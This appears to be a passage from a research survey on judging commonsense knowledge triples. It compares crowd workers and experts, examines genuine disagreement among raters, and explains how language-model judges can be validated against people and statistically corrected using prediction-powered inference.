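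However, these two relations cannot account for much of the fall, because together they make up only about 10% of the CKBP v1 test set. If workers had wrongly accepted half of those triples, correcting the errors would lower the acceptance rate by only 5 points. Workers can reverse cause and effect under other relations too, but nobody has published a count of such errors.

The experts' rule for xIntent is also questionable. The guidelines told them to give the lowest score if the tail was likely to happen after the head. This works for xNeed, because a precondition has to come first, but people usually act to bring about something later. For example, Hank wraps gifts because he wants to give them to his family. The giving comes after the wrapping, so the rule, read literally, would reject a good motive. The experts may not have applied it so literally, but they accepted only 16.3% of the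 xIntent triples in CKBP v2, compared with 21.8% of all its triples, and the rule could explain some of the rejections.

### The experts' agreement

The experts' published agreement is 90.55%, well above the 71.5% for pairs of CKBP v1 workers, but the experts reached it after talking to one another. They first judged 60 practice triples to settle on a common understanding. During the main round, the researchers kept discussing disagreements with them and revising the guidelines. At the end, the experts met to go over every triple that had received both the highest and the lowest score. They could change their scores or agree to disagree, and any new score replaced the old one.

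Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also persuade a hesitant expert to adopt a confident colleague's view, and the agreement figure does not distinguish these effects. The workers had no such discussion, so the gap between their 71.5% agreement and the experts' 90.55% overstates how much more consistent the experts were. Part of the gap also comes from the experts' lopsided labels, which raise chance agreement from about 50% to 66%.

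CKBP v2 also reports a human F1 score of 91.5 out of 100. Fang and colleagues derived the final labels from the experts' answers, then compared each set of answers with those labels. The score therefore measures how well the experts matched their own joint verdict, and an outsider might match it less well.

An earlier check for CKBP v1 is even harder to interpret. Experts added two votes to each triple in 5% of the test set, and the researchers compared the crowd's majority with the labels from all seven votes. The crowd's majority scored 84.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But each majority was at least four votes out of five, so adding two votes could not have changed any label under a simple count.

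### Wrong answers in commonsense benchmarks

Fang and colleagues checked the CKBP v1 labels partly because a 2023 survey by Ernest Davis reported that a substantial fraction of the answers in some commonsense benchmarks were wrong. The survey covered 139 benchmarks, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), and criticised their narrow coverage.

Davis also complained that many benchmark items do not concern common sense at all. For example, CommonsenseQA 2.0, a yes-or-no benchmark, includes the claim that electrons are smaller than mesons. Do, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this complaint in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* by having three postgraduate researchers classify samples of questions. They estimated that 56% of CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 27% of its predecessor, CommonsenseQA, tested other kinds of knowledge, with margins of error of about 10 points.

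The same problem can affect acceptance rates. A worker who knows that male seahorses give birth will rightly mark the fact as valid, because the question is whether it is true, not whether most people know it. A knowledge model could therefore raise its score by generating encyclopedia facts. Do and colleagues found that language models did 4 to 7 points worse on the questions that really required common sense, so the higher score would overstate the model's common sense.

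A newer audit, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), examined HellaSwag, a popular test in which a model picks the best of four endings for a short text. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled all 10,042 validation questions, and people checked a subsample. The answer marked correct was not the best one in only 1.1% of the questions, but 8.0% had more than one correct ending. In 85.1%, at least one wrong ending was utterly implausible, which makes a question too easy.

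The 1.1% figure may be too low, because the prompt told Gemini which ending was supposed to be correct. It is also only indirect evidence about crowds. HellaSwag's correct endings come from existing texts, and people reviewed the questions afterwards, so a wrong answer may not have come from a worker's vote.

### Whether experts are the right standard

Expertise is harder to define for everyday facts, such as whether people wrap gifts in shopping bags, than for medical diagnosis. The four CKBP v2 experts knew the definitions of the relations better than most workers did, but their year or more of research on knowledge graphs gave them no special knowledge of kitchens, families or gifts. If they disagree with a large majority of ordinary people about what usually happens at a birthday party, the majority has the better claim to represent common sense.

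Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* that the correct answer to a commonsense question should be the one people find most plausible. They sampled 250 questions from two benchmarks and had five Prolific workers rate the plausibility of each answer without seeing the other options. In 22.4% of the questions, the answer with the highest average rating was not the benchmark's gold answer. In one of these, Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves. Raters found "proud" the most plausible way for Ash to feel, ahead of "relieved" and "accomplished", but the gold answer was one of the other two.

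Some of these mismatches must be noise, since each average rests on only five ratings. When other workers saw all the options together and picked the best, their majority differed from the gold answer in less than 13% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the averaged ratings. Neither procedure involved experts. But noise does not explain all the mismatches. Palta and colleagues read through the mismatched questions and found that most were ambiguous or had answers that did not fit the question. Such problems were much rarer among the other questions.

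Another approach is to ask about truth and common sense separately. In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026), annotators say whether they personally believe an answer is right and whether it is common sense. The instructions define common sense as what an average adult could be expected to know without formal education or technical expertise. An annotator can accept the fact about male seahorses as true without calling it common sense.

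For generated facts, researchers could divide the work by what each group knows. Experts would check that a tail is the right type for its relation, and workers would judge a plain sentence about everyday life. In the chase example, an expert would move "run" from the feelings to the effects, and workers would then say how often a person being chased runs.

Expert labels can also help weight workers' votes. When Snow and colleagues used a sample of expert labels to estimate each worker's error rates, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 3.4 points for judging the order of events. But with labels like those in CKBP v2, the same method would give less weight to workers who accept facts that are only sometimes true, even if those workers are right.

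## When people really differ about common sense

Majority votes and expert corrections both assume that each fact has one right answer. Suppose two of three workers accept (shopping bag, used for, wrap gifts). The third may have clicked carelessly, or may think that nobody wraps gifts that way. The vote is the same in both cases, and so is the label "at odds" in ComFact. More ratings can help separate the two explanations, because careless errors tend to cancel out in a large panel, while a real difference of opinion recurs in each new group of raters.

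### Disagreement that survives more ratings

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including the one Zhang and colleagues had built with their five-point likelihood scale. For each pair, 50 Mechanical Turk workers used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

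They set aside ten ratings of each pair and fitted two descriptions to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is what random errors around one right answer would produce. The other could combine several bell curves, as if the raters belonged to groups with different answers. Then they checked which description better predicted the ratings they had set aside.

For most pairs, the single curve did as well as several, so people shared one answer and differed only in how close they came to it. For 20% of the pairs, a second group held more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves usually predicted the unseen ratings better. In one such pair, the ratings depended on whether people thought "swatting" something has to be forceful. Ratings varied the most for the commonsense pairs from Zhang and colleagues, although all five datasets had similar levels of variation.

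The 20% differs from the share of facts on which a yes-or-no vote would split, because two groups can both lean towards "likely" and differ only in how strongly. A cut-off would put both groups on the same side.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context, even though raters who know little about a situation have to imagine the rest. They collected ratings of 300 new items in three versions: two single words, two sentences, and a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 with words, 0.41 with sentences, and 0.56 with paragraphs. For example, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that it ruled picnicking out.

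The evidence for separate groups of raters was stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. Longer texts are also more tiring, and tired raters make more errors, but those errors should scatter the ratings rather than sort them into groups. One explanation for the difference is that people who see only a word or two assume the same default meaning, while a story gives each of them more to reason from.

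### What a hundred raters changed

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from existing tests. To keep out careless workers without penalizing honest disagreement, they first tested workers on items to which more than 95% of an earlier group had given the same answer. They also used such items for about a tenth of the real task and removed workers who got too many of them wrong.

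One part of ChaosNLI is similar to judging facts for a story. In one item, Jenny goes to work and leaves a window open a crack. When she comes home, her house is a mess. Workers chose whether it was more likely that a thief pulled the window open or that her husband came home and closed it.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Items | Original label based on | New majority differs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of stories | 1,532 | one answer | 10.6 |
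| Sentence pairs from image captions (SNLI) | 1,514 | three votes of five | 25.0 |
| Sentence pairs from varied texts (MNLI) | 1,599 | three votes of five | 31.8 |

The first row is the best guide to ordinary items because it covers a whole test set. For the other two rows, Nie and colleagues picked items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. If no label with four or five votes would have changed, the changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets.

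An overturned label does not mean that the first five raters were careless. Suppose a question has two answers, and every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally common. The chance that a very large panel would reverse a small panel's verdict is then:

| Small panel's vote | Chance of reversal (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 6 |
| 2 to 1 | 31 |
| 5 to 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 11 |
| 3 to 2 | 34 |

The 34% for a three-to-two vote is not far from the 25% and 32% that Nie and colleagues found, though their sentence pairs had three possible answers. Sampling only five people is enough to explain most of the reversals. If most of a model's generated facts are good, a two-to-one vote to accept a fact is more reliable than the table suggests, and a two-to-one vote to reject one is less reliable.

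Two items show that a larger panel can find either near-agreement or an even split where five raters were divided. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and raters judged whether she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters said this was definitely so, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it was neither definitely right nor definitely wrong. In the other, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute, and raters judged whether the person "is falling to safety". The original vote was three to two and the new one was 50 to 50, a disagreement that adding more workers would not settle.

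Nie and colleagues found that, on most of the story explanations, people either nearly all agreed or were deeply split.

### What people believe and what they think others believe

Common sense is supposed to be shared, so it matters whether people know that others hold the same belief. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Whiting and Watts measured both what people believed and what they thought others believed. According to *Commonsensicality*, an account from their CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania, each participant read 50 claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

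In the study, 2,046 Mechanical Turk participants rated 4,407 claims, with about 23 ratings per claim. According to Liu's (2024) seminar slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, 581 claims came from ConceptNet and 697 from ATOMIC, so 29% were the kind of fact that knowledge models learn from. The rest came from news articles, political campaign emails, well-known sayings and people who wrote claims on request.

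If a share $p_i$ of people agree with claim i, and a share $a_i$ correctly predict which side the majority takes, then the claim's consensus $c_i$ and its "commonsensicality" $m_i$ are

$$c_i = 2\left|p_i-\tfrac12\right|,\qquad m_i=\sqrt{a_i\,c_i}$$

Consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 thought most others would agree. Consensus is 73%, awareness ($a_i$) is 95%, and the claim is 83% commonsensical.

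A majority vote discards most of this disagreement. Twelve of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", which is a majority but a consensus of only 14%.

Plainly worded, factual claims about the physical world scored highest. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Is Common Sense* reports that age, education and political leaning made little difference to people's scores, but people who were better at reading others' thoughts scored higher. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* shows that people overestimated how many others agreed with claims about religion, while their estimates for technical topics were almost exactly right on average.

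Whiting and Watts also asked how much common sense a whole group shares. For a given share of the claims, they looked for the largest share of people who give the same answers. Nobody had rated all 4,407 claims, so they trained a model on the 102,300 real ratings to predict the missing ones. They then ran the search on 50 claims that ranged from widely shared to disputed. By Liu's account, about 8% of people agreed on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody agreed on half. These figures are probably too high, because the predicted answers agreed with one another more than real ones do.

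This result is a smaller problem for evaluating single facts than it seems. If 90% of people give the usual answer to each of 25 claims, and their answers are independent, only about 7% give the usual answer to all 25. People can therefore differ in their complete sets of beliefs and still produce a clear majority on nearly every fact. The result does undermine the idea of an average worker whose common sense represents everyone's.

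### Language models as survey respondents

The same group later tested 35 language models on the claims. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) gave each model, like each person, a score based on how often its own answer matched the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority.

The 35 models averaged 71.9%. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, reached 82.3% and scored higher than 64.5% of the people, but 25 models scored below the median person. The ranking is of little use now because it excludes the strongest models of late 2026. The scoring method also treats every majority alike, so a respondent who sides with the 43% minority on "showing up" loses as much as one who denies that accountants are good at mathematics, which 89% of people accept. A low score can therefore come partly from taking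 the minority side on claims that have no settled answer.

In a second comparison, Nguyen and colleagues scored the claims instead of the respondents. They treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of a population that agrees, and computed how commonsensical each claim would be in that population. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43. The scores from two random halves of the human respondents correlated with each other at 0.60.

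A model could in principle score higher than the 0.60 correlation between the two halves of the human sample. Each half had only about 12 ratings per claim, whereas the models' scores were compared with those of the full sample. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the full sample's reliability is about 0.75, so a perfect prediction of people's opinions would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the full sample's scores. The models were therefore further from matching people than the published comparison suggests. Many of them put nearly all their probability on one answer, which is a poor match for a population split 57 to 43.

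### Two questions for every answer

Two annotators for *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* judged seven possible answers to each of 250 questions. For every answer, they said whether they personally believed it was correct and whether they believed most others would agree. These two prompts were modelled on Whiting and Watts's.

The paper reverses Whiting and Watts's use of "consensus" and "awareness". It calls a person's own belief "awareness" and their view of what others believe "consensus", whereas Whiting and Watts calculate consensus from people's own beliefs and awareness from their predictions about others. Anyone comparing figures from the two studies has to swap the names.

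The two annotators' agreement (Gwet's AC2) was 0.84 on their own beliefs and 0.91 on what others would think. The higher agreement about others is consistent with people knowing what is usual even when their own habits differ. But with only two annotators, the difference may reflect those two people more than the questions. Adjudication then settled their disagreements, so the test has a single answer key.

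The two questions would suit generated facts. A worker who wraps presents in shopping bags could say yes to the first and no to the second, without having to choose between answering honestly and guessing what the researchers want. But the second question cannot replace the first, because people misjudge others on some subjects, as the religious claims show.

### How an argument moves a rating

Raters sometimes disagree because they imagine different circumstances. Palta and colleagues measured how much suggesting a circumstance can change a rating. They took 100 questions from two commonsense tests, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and kept the official answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of these 200 answers. Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it, and five with both, which made 3,000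 new ratings.

One question is where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the official answer is the bedroom. The argument against it is that many people share a bedroom. The rater learns nothing about the person in the question from this argument, and is only reminded that the person might share a bedroom.

The table sets the new average ratings, from 1 to 5, beside the earlier group's ratings without an argument.

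| Answers rated | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, official | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, official | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against the official answers lowered their ratings by 1.39 points on Social IQA and 1.08 on CommonsenseQA. On Social IQA, the average fell from "likely" to below "plausible", so a cut-off at "plausible" would mark a typical right answer as invalid. All six overall shifts in the ratings were statistically significant except the effect of supporting arguments on Social IQA (p = 0.069).

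Even supporting arguments lowered the ratings of official answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. The baseline ratings came from different people, so the raters in the new groups may also have been stricter. Comparing the "for" and "against" ratings avoids that problem because both sets were new, and the gap between them is still 0.6 to 1.1 points in every row.

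Workers who judge a fact without context have to imagine the circumstances themselves. One thinks of a private bedroom and another of a shared one, so they give different ratings even though they may agree about bedrooms in general. Researchers can reduce this disagreement by stating the circumstances in the question. They should be wary of showing workers a model's explanation of its own fact, since even a wrong answer gained almost half a point from a supporting argument.

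### Raters from different countries

We can infer little about culture from the small effect of age and politics in Whiting and Watts's study. Knowledge at Wharton describes research across cultures and societies as a next step for Whiting and Watts. Many of the ratings behind knowledge models come from only a few countries. The workers for PARA-COMET and DiffuCOMET were all in the United States, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski admitted only workers from five English-speaking countries.

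In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that the field often treats Western norms as universal. Much of their evidence concerns hate speech, safety and moral values, on which people probably differ more than on everyday facts such as the uses of paper. The review is a reason to check everyday facts for the same problem, but it does not show how large the problem is there.

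Suppose 90% of workers in one country agree that guests take off their shoes when they enter a house, but only 30% in another do. If three workers rate the fact and the majority decides, it would be accepted 97% of the time in the first country and 22% of the time in the second. Drawing workers equally from both countries would not make the verdict fairer, because the fact would pass 65% of the time, depending on who happened to rate it, and the label would describe neither country.

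A direct test would have two separate panels in each of two countries rate the same 500 facts. Verdicts will differ somewhat even between panels from the same country, and only the additional difference between countries could be cultural. With three workers per panel, this would take 6,000 ratings. The researchers would also have to check that all the workers understood the wording, or they might mistake a language problem for a cultural difference.

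### Keeping the votes or keeping a verdict

The best argument for keeping every vote is that nobody can recover the votes from a verdict. Keeping them also lets people compute a verdict with whatever threshold suits their purpose. A program that suggests what to do when the wrapping paper runs out can use an idea that 40% of people find sensible, while one that looks for mistakes in stories should probably rely on facts that nearly everyone accepts. Nie and colleagues used the votes to show that the models of 2020 were almost perfect on items that people agreed about and barely better than guessing on the most disputed ones, a contrast that a single accuracy figure hides. Researchers still use the two sets of sentence pairs, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on training models with ambiguous labels.

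However, someone choosing between two knowledge models needs a ranking, and three votes give a very poor estimate of public opinion. If 70% of people accept a fact, three workers will all accept it 34% of the time, and a majority of them will reject it 22% of the time. A hundred ratings for each of 5,000 facts would give a good estimate, but at $15 an hour and ten seconds per rating, they would cost about $20,800 per model, compared with $625 for three ratings per fact. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that most items have one shared answer, and errors on individual facts partly cancel out over thousands of them. Keeping every vote also means keeping votes from bots and careless workers.

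Researchers can't tell from a split vote alone why annotators disagreed. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish five sources of trouble with labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. The nurse and the headache are a case of error, "used for" is a case of ambiguity, and klebsiella is a case of impossibility. Researchers can reduce all three with training, clearer phrases and an opt-out. Only subjectivity and identity are reasons to preserve the disagreement as information about people.

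A majority verdict or the share of favourable votes is good enough for ranking models, provided that the researchers also release the individual ratings. Chun and colleagues released the individual ratings for their 300 ambiguous remarks. In one, a teammate says "Well, that went... great" after losing most of a day's work, and all three annotators chose sadness. In another, somebody offers to make dinner yet again, and the annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy. Both remarks have the gold label "sadness", and only the individual ratings show that the annotators disagreed about the second.

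To learn how people divide over a model's facts, researchers can pay a larger panel to rate a small random sample of them. Fifty ratings for each of 200 facts would cost about $420 on the same assumptions. The ratings would show how many facts are disputed, though they would not settle the disputes.

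## Language models as judges in place of workers

If a program could predict how workers would rate a fact, new evaluations would cost almost nothing, and researchers could repeat old ones without Mechanical Turk. Researchers first tried training small models on workers' ratings. More recently, they have asked general language models the same questions they asked workers.

### Critics trained on workers' ratings

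West and colleagues trained a critic model to score GPT-3's facts, and they discarded the facts that scored below a cut-off. They collected 10,000 labels for the critic, each from a single worker, and used 8,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for testing. The critic began as RoBERTa-Large, a language model often used for classifying text. It worked best when first trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

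Researchers tested what the critic relied on by using versions that were given only part of each fact. They measured average precision, which shows how well the scores rank accepted facts above the rest (100 is perfect). Random scores got 79.3, scores based on the head alone got 86.2, and the full critic, which used the whole fact, got 94.0. Removing the effect of how head and tail fit together lowered the full critic's result to 87.1, so almost half of its improvement over chance came from comparing the two parts. A critic needs that comparison to reject the claim that a person who cannot find his shirt is, as a result, wearing a shirt.

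A stricter cut-off raises the acceptance rate but discards more good facts. The published sizes and acceptance rates make it possible to estimate how many:

| Facts kept (millions) | Discarded in this step (millions) | Acceptable among those discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 to 5.1 | 1.4 | about 41% |
| 5.1 to 4.4 | 0.7 | about 69% |
| 4.4 to 3.0 | 1.4 | about 83% |
| 3.0 to 2.5 | 0.5 | about 90% |

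The last step threw away roughly nine good facts for every bad one and raised the acceptance rate by about one point.

West and colleagues also trained smaller critics for other collections, including the human-written ATOMIC-2020, with 1,400 labels each. The results for these critics weaken the claim that GPT-3's filtered facts are better than human-written ones. When each critic kept the 40% of its test facts that it rated highest, workers had accepted 91.7% of the kept facts in both collections. When the critics kept only 20%, workers had accepted 98.3% of GPT-3's facts and 90.0% of ATOMIC-2020's, but this comparison used only 60 facts per collection, so the gap could be due to chance.

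A critic trained on workers' ratings can average out careless slips, which follow no pattern, but it can learn the mistakes that workers share. If workers often mistake a consequence for a motive, the critic will learn to accept the claim that people transfer to a university because they want to be expelled. Asking similar workers to rate the filtered facts would not expose the problem, because they would make the same mistake.

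### The ComFact linker

The DiffuCOMET study scores relevance with a similar trained model, called a fact linker, which Gao and colleagues first developed for ComFact. On ROCStories, the best linker had an F1 of 0.763, compared with 0.952 for workers and 0.375 for calling every candidate relevant. On film summaries, its F1 was only 0.651.

Facts whose relevance depended on the surrounding text were harder to find. In the small-talk dialogues, a linker that read the full context found 75% of the facts relevant to a statement on its own, but only 65% of those whose relevance came from the statements around it.

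Gaps in the labels also affect the linker. Gao and colleagues left out contested facts, so the linker never learned from them. If workers dismissed a useful fact before they saw the whole story, the linker would learn to reject it too.

### Asking a general model

A general language model can judge plausibility without being trained on ratings. In their CKBP v2 study, Fang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether each triple was plausible. Its F1 was 45.9 out of 100, compared with 36.1 for accepting every triple, as 22.1% of the test set was plausible. On the triples that the researchers had chosen because another model confidently accepted them, ChatGPT scored 26.9, below the 38.6 for accepting everything. Vera, a model trained on about seven million commonsense statements, scored 52.1 overall.

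However, ChatGPT and the experts were answering slightly different questions. The experts applied a strict rule, so a model could have lost points for accepting things that are only sometimes true, even if that was a sensible answer to the question it was given. The 45.9 is now of historical interest, but the same mismatch can occur with any model unless the prompt contains the same answers and definitions that people were given.

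How well a model agrees with people also depends on how researchers extract its judgment. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 55 everyday questions, each with several possible answers that people had scored by preference. When asked to rank the answers, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral gave a ranking that correlated with people's at 0.32. The correlation was 0.48 when the researchers instead ranked the answers by the probability Mistral assigned to the words. For the colours of objects, Qwen2, a model of the same size, did better when asked (0.57) than when its word probabilities were used (0.50). Word probabilities also reflect reporting bias, since texts seldom mention that penguins are black.

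*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) instead compares a model's internal representations with people's ratings of how probable events are. This may help explain where a model's judgment comes from, but a prompted answer is easier to compare with a worker's.

Palta and colleagues asked 17 models the same plausibility questions they asked people, with and without GPT-4o's arguments. Each cell below gives the Social IQA result, then the CommonsenseQA result, on the 1-to-5 scale.

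| | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answers, no argument | 4.11 / 4.35 | 3.98 / 4.30 | 3.51 / 3.64 |
| Wrong answers, no argument | 2.34 / 2.41 | 2.26 / 2.24 | 2.44 / 2.40 |
| Wrong answers, change after an argument for | +0.47 / +0.45 | +0.88 / +1.03 | +0.82 / +0.92 |
| Official answers, change after an argument against | −1.39 / −1.08 | −1.70 / −1.74 | −1.09 / −1.21 |

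Without arguments, the OpenAI models' averages were close to people's, although models and people could still have disagreed on many individual answers. Supporting arguments shifted the judgments of both groups of models about twice as much as they shifted people's. A model judge should therefore be given only the fact and its context, not the generating model's reasons for it.

### Checking a judge against people

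A model judge can accept nearly the same share of facts as people do and still accept the wrong ones. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) compares three model judges of knowledge triples. They called similar shares of the triples true (79.9%, 76.2% and 83.9%) but differed in how many they called false. Llama-4-Scout called 19.9% false, while Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called fewer than 2% false and rated most of the remainder plausible. Llama-4-Scout used fixed web searches, whereas the other two wrote their own, so the models may not be the only cause of the difference.

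A proper check has the judge and several people rate the same facts. The judge's average agreement with each person can then be compared with the average agreement between two people. Baghel and colleagues did this for STRIVE by having six models rate the same sentences as the eight people. Eight people form 28 pairs, so the difference is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{h}\kappa(\text{model},h)-\frac{1}{28}\sum_{h<h'}\kappa(h,h')$$

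For GPT-5.1, the two averages were 0.530 and 0.529. Baghel and colleagues recalculated Δ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and passed a judge if Δ stayed above −0.05 in at least 95% of them. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed.

This is good evidence that a 2025 model could replace one rater on a task close to judging validity, but it does not show that the model could replace a panel of three. The best judge also got only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences right, where people disagreed most. Newer models may do better, but a yes-or-no verdict depends on this part of the scale, and a test of mostly obvious facts would hide the weakness.

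A judge can look better than people when it is compared with their majority vote instead of with individuals, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose the judge and three people are each independently right 80% of the time, and half the facts are valid. Two people agree on 68% of the facts, but the judge agrees with the majority on 73.8%, because the majority is right more often than any one person.

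Asking the same model a question several times does not replace a panel of raters. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers to general questions three times each. One model gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers and the other for 92.3%, so a majority vote over three runs would nearly always return the first score. However, the models' scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967, so disagreement among them cannot explain the poor match.

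The result also depends on which people the judge is compared with. In November 2026, Narayanan reported that one judge of the news summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers, so it looked well validated against the first panel and useless against the second. Increasing the model's size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

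This result is for summaries, and the split may be smaller for commonsense facts. Some split is still likely for CKBP, because by the earlier estimate, a judge that matched every expert label would contradict the crowd on at least 32% of the triples. A published agreement figure therefore needs a description of the panel and the question it was asked.

### When the same model writes and judges

Models from one family may share both knowledge and mistakes, so a model judging another from its family can miss an error that it would have made itself. Palta and colleagues also cite evidence that language models recognise and favour their own outputs. In their experiment, GPT-4o's arguments against the official answers lowered the OpenAI models' ratings of those answers more than the other models' ratings. This is consistent with models favouring their own family, but the two groups differed in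 other ways, and arguments for the answers changed both groups' ratings by about the same amount.

STRIVE contains a clearer warning. The models revised their sets of sentences using feedback from a judge, which was GPT-5.1 for the sets by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the percentage of sets that met every requirement, including some about the scene and the characters' appearance.

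| Writer | Judge | First attempt (%) | After revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 28.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-30B | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | 28.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-30B | 51.7 | 56.4 |

Revision more than doubled the success rate as judged by GPT-5.1, but produced no clear improvement as judged by Qwen3-30B, which had no part in these revisions. Qwen3-30B had failed the comparison with people, so its judgments may have missed a real improvement. The revisions may also have fitted the sentences to what GPT-5.1 tends to rate highly. Human ratings of the same sets before and after revision would show whether the sentences improved.

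The DiffuCOMET study runs a similar risk, since its relevance scores and most of its training facts came from ComFact linkers. Gao and colleagues also required a linker score above 0.97 to count a fact as novel. They tuned the thresholds by checking 100 results by hand, which limits gross errors, but the linkers' biases still affect the training facts, relevance scores and novelty counts.

Human ratings are an independent check on a model judge only if people produce them. Suppose a judge agrees with human raters on 70% of facts, but a fifth of the ratings come from workers who copy the judge's answers. Measured agreement would rise to 76%. For the validation sample, it is worth paying for raters whom the researchers know or can supervise.

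### Letting people correct the judge's average

Researchers do not have to choose between a model judge and workers. The judge can rate thousands of facts, while people rate a random sample that reveals how far the judge's average is off. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate for yes-or-no verdicts, which in simpler notation is

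$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(J_j-H_j)$$

Researchers can correct a judge's acceptance rate by having both the judge and people rate a separate sample of facts. For example, suppose a judge accepts 85% of 5,000 facts. On 500 others from the same knowledge model, it accepts 86% and people accept 80%, so it is six percentage points too lenient. Subtracting six points from 85% gives a corrected acceptance rate of 79%.

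On average, this gives the same rate as having people rate everything. It does not correct people's own mistakes. Unlike the correction for workers' errors under majority voting, it needs no separate error rates for valid and invalid facts.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. If p is the judge's acceptance rate, d the share of facts on which it disagrees with people, and b its average excess, the variance of the estimate is

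$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-b^2}{m}$$

If the judge in the example disagrees with people on 14% of the facts, the margin of error is 3.4 points, only slightly below the 3.5 points from the 500 human verdicts alone. If the judge disagreed on 5% and were three points too lenient, the margin would be 2.2 points. People alone would have to rate about 1,270 facts to match that.

A good knowledge model makes the judge's task harder. If people accept 95% of its facts, even an unbiased judge must disagree with them on fewer than about 4% before the formula improves on the 500 human verdicts. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

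$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar H+\lambda\,(\bar J_n-\bar J_m)$$

$\bar H$ is people's acceptance rate on the shared sample, and $\bar J_n$ and $\bar J_m$ are the judge's rates on the two sets of facts. A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. In the example with 14% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.54, which lowers the margin to 3.0 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that, with enough data, the tuned estimate never does worse than the human ratings alone.

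In the same paper's simulations, uncorrected judge scores falsely showed differences between systems. The paper sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items, but that is far too few to estimate an acceptance rate, because if people accept 80% of the facts, 15 verdicts give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The human part costs about $63 if three workers rate each of 500 facts, under the earlier assumptions about pay and speed. Comparing two knowledge models requires a sample from each, because the judge's scores may be six points too high for one and only one point too high for the other. This method can also rescore outputs from the Mechanical Turk years, if they were kept.

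A relevance score that averages over the facts for each story would need more care. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with a similar problem in search, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole query. The standard method cannot handle that mismatch, so the paper reworks the calculation.

If people check only the facts that the judge rates as doubtful, the simple formula gives the wrong answer, because the judge's errors on those facts are not typical of its errors overall. Most of these methods assume that researchers fix the sampling plan in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a version for comparisons chosen based on earlier answers. For an ordinary acceptance rate, it is simpler to draw the human sample at random before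 anyone looks at the judge's verdicts.
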